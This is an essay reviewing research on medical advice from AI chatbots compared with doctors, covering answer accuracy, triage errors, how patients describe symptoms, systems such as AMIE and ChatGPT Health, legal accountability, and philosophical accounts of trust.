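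Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians judged the model's answers, and the researchers then classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. They showed some of the doctors' and the model's answers to 300 people without medical expertise, 100 in each of three experiments.

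In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a program had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In the second experiment, participants rated answers without knowing who had written them. They rated the model's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them.

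Some of the "low accuracy" answers were not clearly wrong, since an answer was classed this way if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes". The doctors also seem to have written in a hurry. One answer, about how an American football player should tape his fingers, is full of typing errors and hard to follow. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that people without medical training can't reliably tell from the text whether medical advice is right. A much smaller comparison, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), supports this. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably.

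People's trust in medical advice depends partly on who they think gave it. In Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, participants trusted the model's accurate answers more if the researchers said a doctor had given them. In two larger experiments published in 2024, with 2,280 participants in total, Moritz Reis and colleagues found that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic if the label said it came from an AI, even an AI working with a doctor. Someone who can't judge the advice itself can sensibly prefer the doctor's label, provided doctors are right more often than chatbots. But the label also makes people more likely to believe a doctor's mistakes.

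Sincere doctors also tell patients when they are unsure. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave the chatbots 112 written cases and asked how urgently each person needed help and how confident the chatbot was. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency. Some users treat a chatbot's confidence as evidence. One person in Bean and colleagues' experiment explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

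But a chatbot's confidence can be useful even if the chatbot isn't sincere. A weather service's 70% chance of rain is informative if it rains on about 70% of such days, whether or not the computer that produced the number believes anything. Developers could likewise check whether a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and retrain it if it doesn't.

Clinical language can also mislead the models. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. Reuters reported in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that the models accepted mistakes more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that appeals to authority also made the models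 more likely to accept a false claim, while most other kinds of bad argument made them less likely to. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, told HealthExec in *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct.

If a patient asks a chatbot to explain a discharge letter that contains a mistake, the chatbot may repeat the mistake in plainer English. A doctor who trusts a colleague's letter might repeat it too, and do so sincerely. In this case the patient needs a person or software that checks the letter against another source.

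### Fitting the advice to the patient

A doctor asks questions until she knows enough about the patient to advise him. Bean and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when the patient has to decide what to mention.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Bean and colleagues then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, and each group produced 600 responses.

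When given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. People without the models chose the right response about as often as those using them, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

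| How often at least one relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model named one when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop from the first row to the second suggests that the models often did not get the information they needed, or misread it. The drop to the third row shows that participants often did not use what the models told them. In roughly half or more of the conversations where a model named a relevant condition, the participant left it out of the final answer. Participants were bad at picking out the relevant conditions from among the models' wrong suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34%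 were right, and only 39% of the conditions on participants' final lists were right.

In one transcript, the scenario described gallstones, but the participant didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would normally ask about these details, which might have pointed to gallstones. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out something important. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

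In another scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Their messages were very similar, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about this. But the symptoms both participants reported were alarming even without a sudden onset, so the advice to lie down was medically wrong as well as a failure of communication.

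The participants were paid £2.25 to imagine having symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might panic. More importantly, nobody in the experiment consulted a doctor, so the results compare chatbots with search engines but don't show how much a doctor's questions would have helped.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how well it works with people.

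All three models in the experiment date from 2024. Researchers have since tested newer ones, but mostly on written cases with no patient to talk to. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In that study, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended an acceptable level of urgency in 88.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82.0% and Grok 4.1 in 75.3%. In high-risk cases, they recommended too little urgency 8%, 16% and 22% of the time.

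OpenAI launched a consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, but those answers covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as strokes.

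Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that such figures depend heavily on the format in which the model must answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and forbidden it to ask questions. On an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues prepared themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

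On the original emergency cases, free-text answers had the opposite effect. Six models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free-text answers to patient-style messages. All of the free-text answers that fell short still recommended same-day care, which counted as an error because the right answer was to go to an emergency department immediately. A same-day appointment may still be too late for someone who can hardly breathe, so the format doesn't explain the whole problem.

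Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that in 60% of the free-text answers to these cases, the advice about going to hospital depended on something the patient was asked to check or report. This is closer to what a doctor does, and the model can't get credit for it in a test with a single message. But it helps only if the patient checks and replies, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms.

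ChatGPT Health also failed to tailor its response to a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The tool displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 versions where his message described only his symptoms and history, but in none where the message also included normal test results. Normal blood tests would not reassure a doctor who understood why he was telling her about the pills.

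### Checking that the patient has understood

Google built some of a doctor's habits into AMIE, a chatbot that takes patients' medical histories. AMIE chooses its questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. Before it suggests any diagnosis, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections. Afterwards, it confirms that the patient has understood and answers further questions. These steps serve some of the functions of a communicative intention, whether or not AMIE has one.

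Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 patients at a clinic in Boston, up to five days before their appointments, and analysed the 98 who went on to see a doctor or nurse practitioner. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but clarified or corrected something on three occasions. Live Well News, in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), reports that up to six chats needed clarification or correction.

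For 90% of the patients, AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the diagnosis that reviewers took from their medical records eight weeks later. Its first suggestion was right for 56%. Physicians who didn't know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as those of the clinic's own staff, though they found the staff's plans more practical and cost-effective. This comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The staff could examine the patients, and most of the staff who answered a survey had read AMIE's conversation or its summary beforehand.

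AMIE's 90% measures what AMIE listed, so it is comparable to the 66% to 73% of conversations in which the 2024 models in Bean and colleagues' experiment named a relevant condition. The 34.5% from that experiment isn't comparable because it measures what participants took away from the conversation. AMIE still did better than the 2024 models, perhaps because it used a newer model, asked more questions, or talked to people who really had the symptoms. The AMIE study had no group of patients without AMIE, so it can't show whether checking patients' understanding improved that understanding.

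A randomised trial at two hospitals in western China provides better evidence that a chatbot can help patients communicate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,069 patients and carers. Two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes with a chatbot, which then sent a report to the specialist they were about to see. Patients who used it on their own had shorter consultations than those who did not use it (an average of 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41). They also rated communication with the specialist as easier (3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44) and found the specialist more attentive.

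The patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have affected their ratings. Specialists in the comparison group received a report giving only the patient's age and sex, so a good questionnaire might have helped too. This chatbot prepared people for a conversation with a doctor rather than replacing it, so the patient and the specialist could still correct any errors in the report.

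Patients can also learn to communicate better with a chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Half of them first watched video lessons of 30 seconds or less on topics such as how to start and end a conversation with the chatbot. Evaluators who did not know which people had watched the lessons read the conversations and scored how aware each person was of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. The lessons also led to longer conversations, which gave the evaluators more signs of awareness to find. The trial shows that people can get more out of this chatbot, but it had no group receiving ordinary care, so it does not show that the chatbot is as good as a doctor.

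More thorough answers may not help patients who find them hard to follow. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete, though with only 15 raters this is weak evidence. Better information also doesn't always improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya in which a language model assisted the clinicians, not the patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians used the model and 2.0% of the others, and the trial found no significant effect.

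### Answering for it

A patient harmed by a doctor's advice can complain to the doctor's employer, sue the doctor, or report her to the licensing body. She knows this, so she has a reason to be careful even with patients she dislikes. A clinic that offers a chatbot can be held responsible for its advice, much as a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer about fares. It is harder to hold anyone responsible for medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker has usually warned people not to rely on it for that.

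Disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 26% of language models' answers to such questions contained one in 2022, but only about 1% did in 2025. A company can still put a disclaimer in its terms of use, which may give it some legal protection, but few patients will see it there.

It is less clear how much patients lose when the warnings disappear. A warning attached to every answer doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use consumer tools to decide how urgently they need care despite explicit disclaimers. AMIE's disclaimers were more useful because the patient had an appointment within five days with someone who could correct a mistake.

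A warning might also prompt people to check what they read, but few seem to do so. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it against another source. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users were relatively cautious about acting on a chatbot's advice but seldom checked whether it was right.

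Some lawmakers have focused on chatbots that pose as clinicians. California's AB 489, which took effect in January 2026, forbids companies to use titles, phrases or design features that imply that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional. The boards that license those professionals can enforce the ban. Illinois went further with psychotherapy in August 2025, when it banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals there may still use AI for administrative and supporting work.

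The California law is aimed at chatbots that lead a patient to believe a nurse is writing to him. A patient who believes this thinks that somebody has given him her word and could lose her licence over it. If the chatbot truthfully says that it is a program, he no longer believes this, but the law doesn't make anyone accountable for the advice, so he still has nobody to complain to if it is wrong.

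### Whom does the patient trust?

Patients often listen to how a doctor phrases her advice as well as to what she recommends. If an oncologist says "We could try another round of chemotherapy", a patient may infer that she doubts it will work, because he is trying to recognise what she intends him to understand. If a chatbot writes the same sentence and intends nothing by it, he may wrongly infer the same doubt. A doctor's use of a chatbot can also convey something nobody meant. A patient who discovers that a model wrote her doctor's kind email may conclude that he had no time for her.

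A patient who asks a chatbot instead of a doctor may miss what the doctor would have hinted at. That is a real loss, but it matters less when the patient needs a fact, such as whether he can take ibuprofen with his other tablets. Patients also misread hints, so an oncologist who thinks further treatment is pointless should say so. A chatbot can write out the reasons for and against a treatment, so the patient doesn't have to infer them from its tone.

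The philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues that medical AI can be reliable but not trustworthy because, as *When the Algorithm Speaks First* explains, it has no commitments to betray. Mainz, in *Medical AI*, discusses another part of Hatherley's argument, which is that when a patient trusts a clinician to do something, the clinician acquires a moral obligation to do it, and that a program can't acquire one.

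That last step seems doubtful even for people. A doctor owes a suspicious patient the same care as a trusting one, so her obligations seem to come from taking him on as a patient, not from his attitude to her. If so, the important question about a medical chatbot is whether anyone has taken on those obligations. A clinic can take them on whether or not its patients are right to say they trust the software.

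In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous when so much is at stake. They argue that people's intentions are present in the systems they build, though mediated by technology. A patient can therefore consider a system's intentions as well as its reliability and competence. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms* quotes their description of a weaker, indirect kind of trust, which rests on the intentions of the people who develop a system or control its quality.

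Some patients seem to trust the people who use medical AI at least as much as the AI itself. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' trust in AI depended on their earlier experiences with health professionals and on having professionals who were accountable for their care.

Indirect trust is a good answer to the charge of confusion. It also gives patients a reason to ask what a chatbot's developer wants, since a company that wants people to get well may train its chatbot differently from one that wants them to keep chatting. But developers' intentions are general, and nobody at OpenAI had any intention about this student's headache. Well-meaning developers can also build a system that underestimates asthma attacks. A patient deciding whether to follow a particular answer needs to know how often the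 system is right about cases like his, and he can't learn that from its developers' intentions.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* also describes an account of trust by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues that doesn't require the machine to have commitments. On this account, trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring it less, so evidence can justify trust by degrees. The Boston clinic relied on AMIE but did not trust it in this sense, because a physician watched every chat. No physician had to stop a chat, which gives the clinic some reason to watch less closely next time, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare disasters.

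The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the task. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* defines trust in medical AI as giving a system discretion over a specific task. In Boston, the system took patients' histories and suggested diagnoses for a doctor to consider, and the clinic's staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. A student alone with a severe headache who asks a chatbot whether to go to hospital is trusting it with a decision that the clinic left to its staff.
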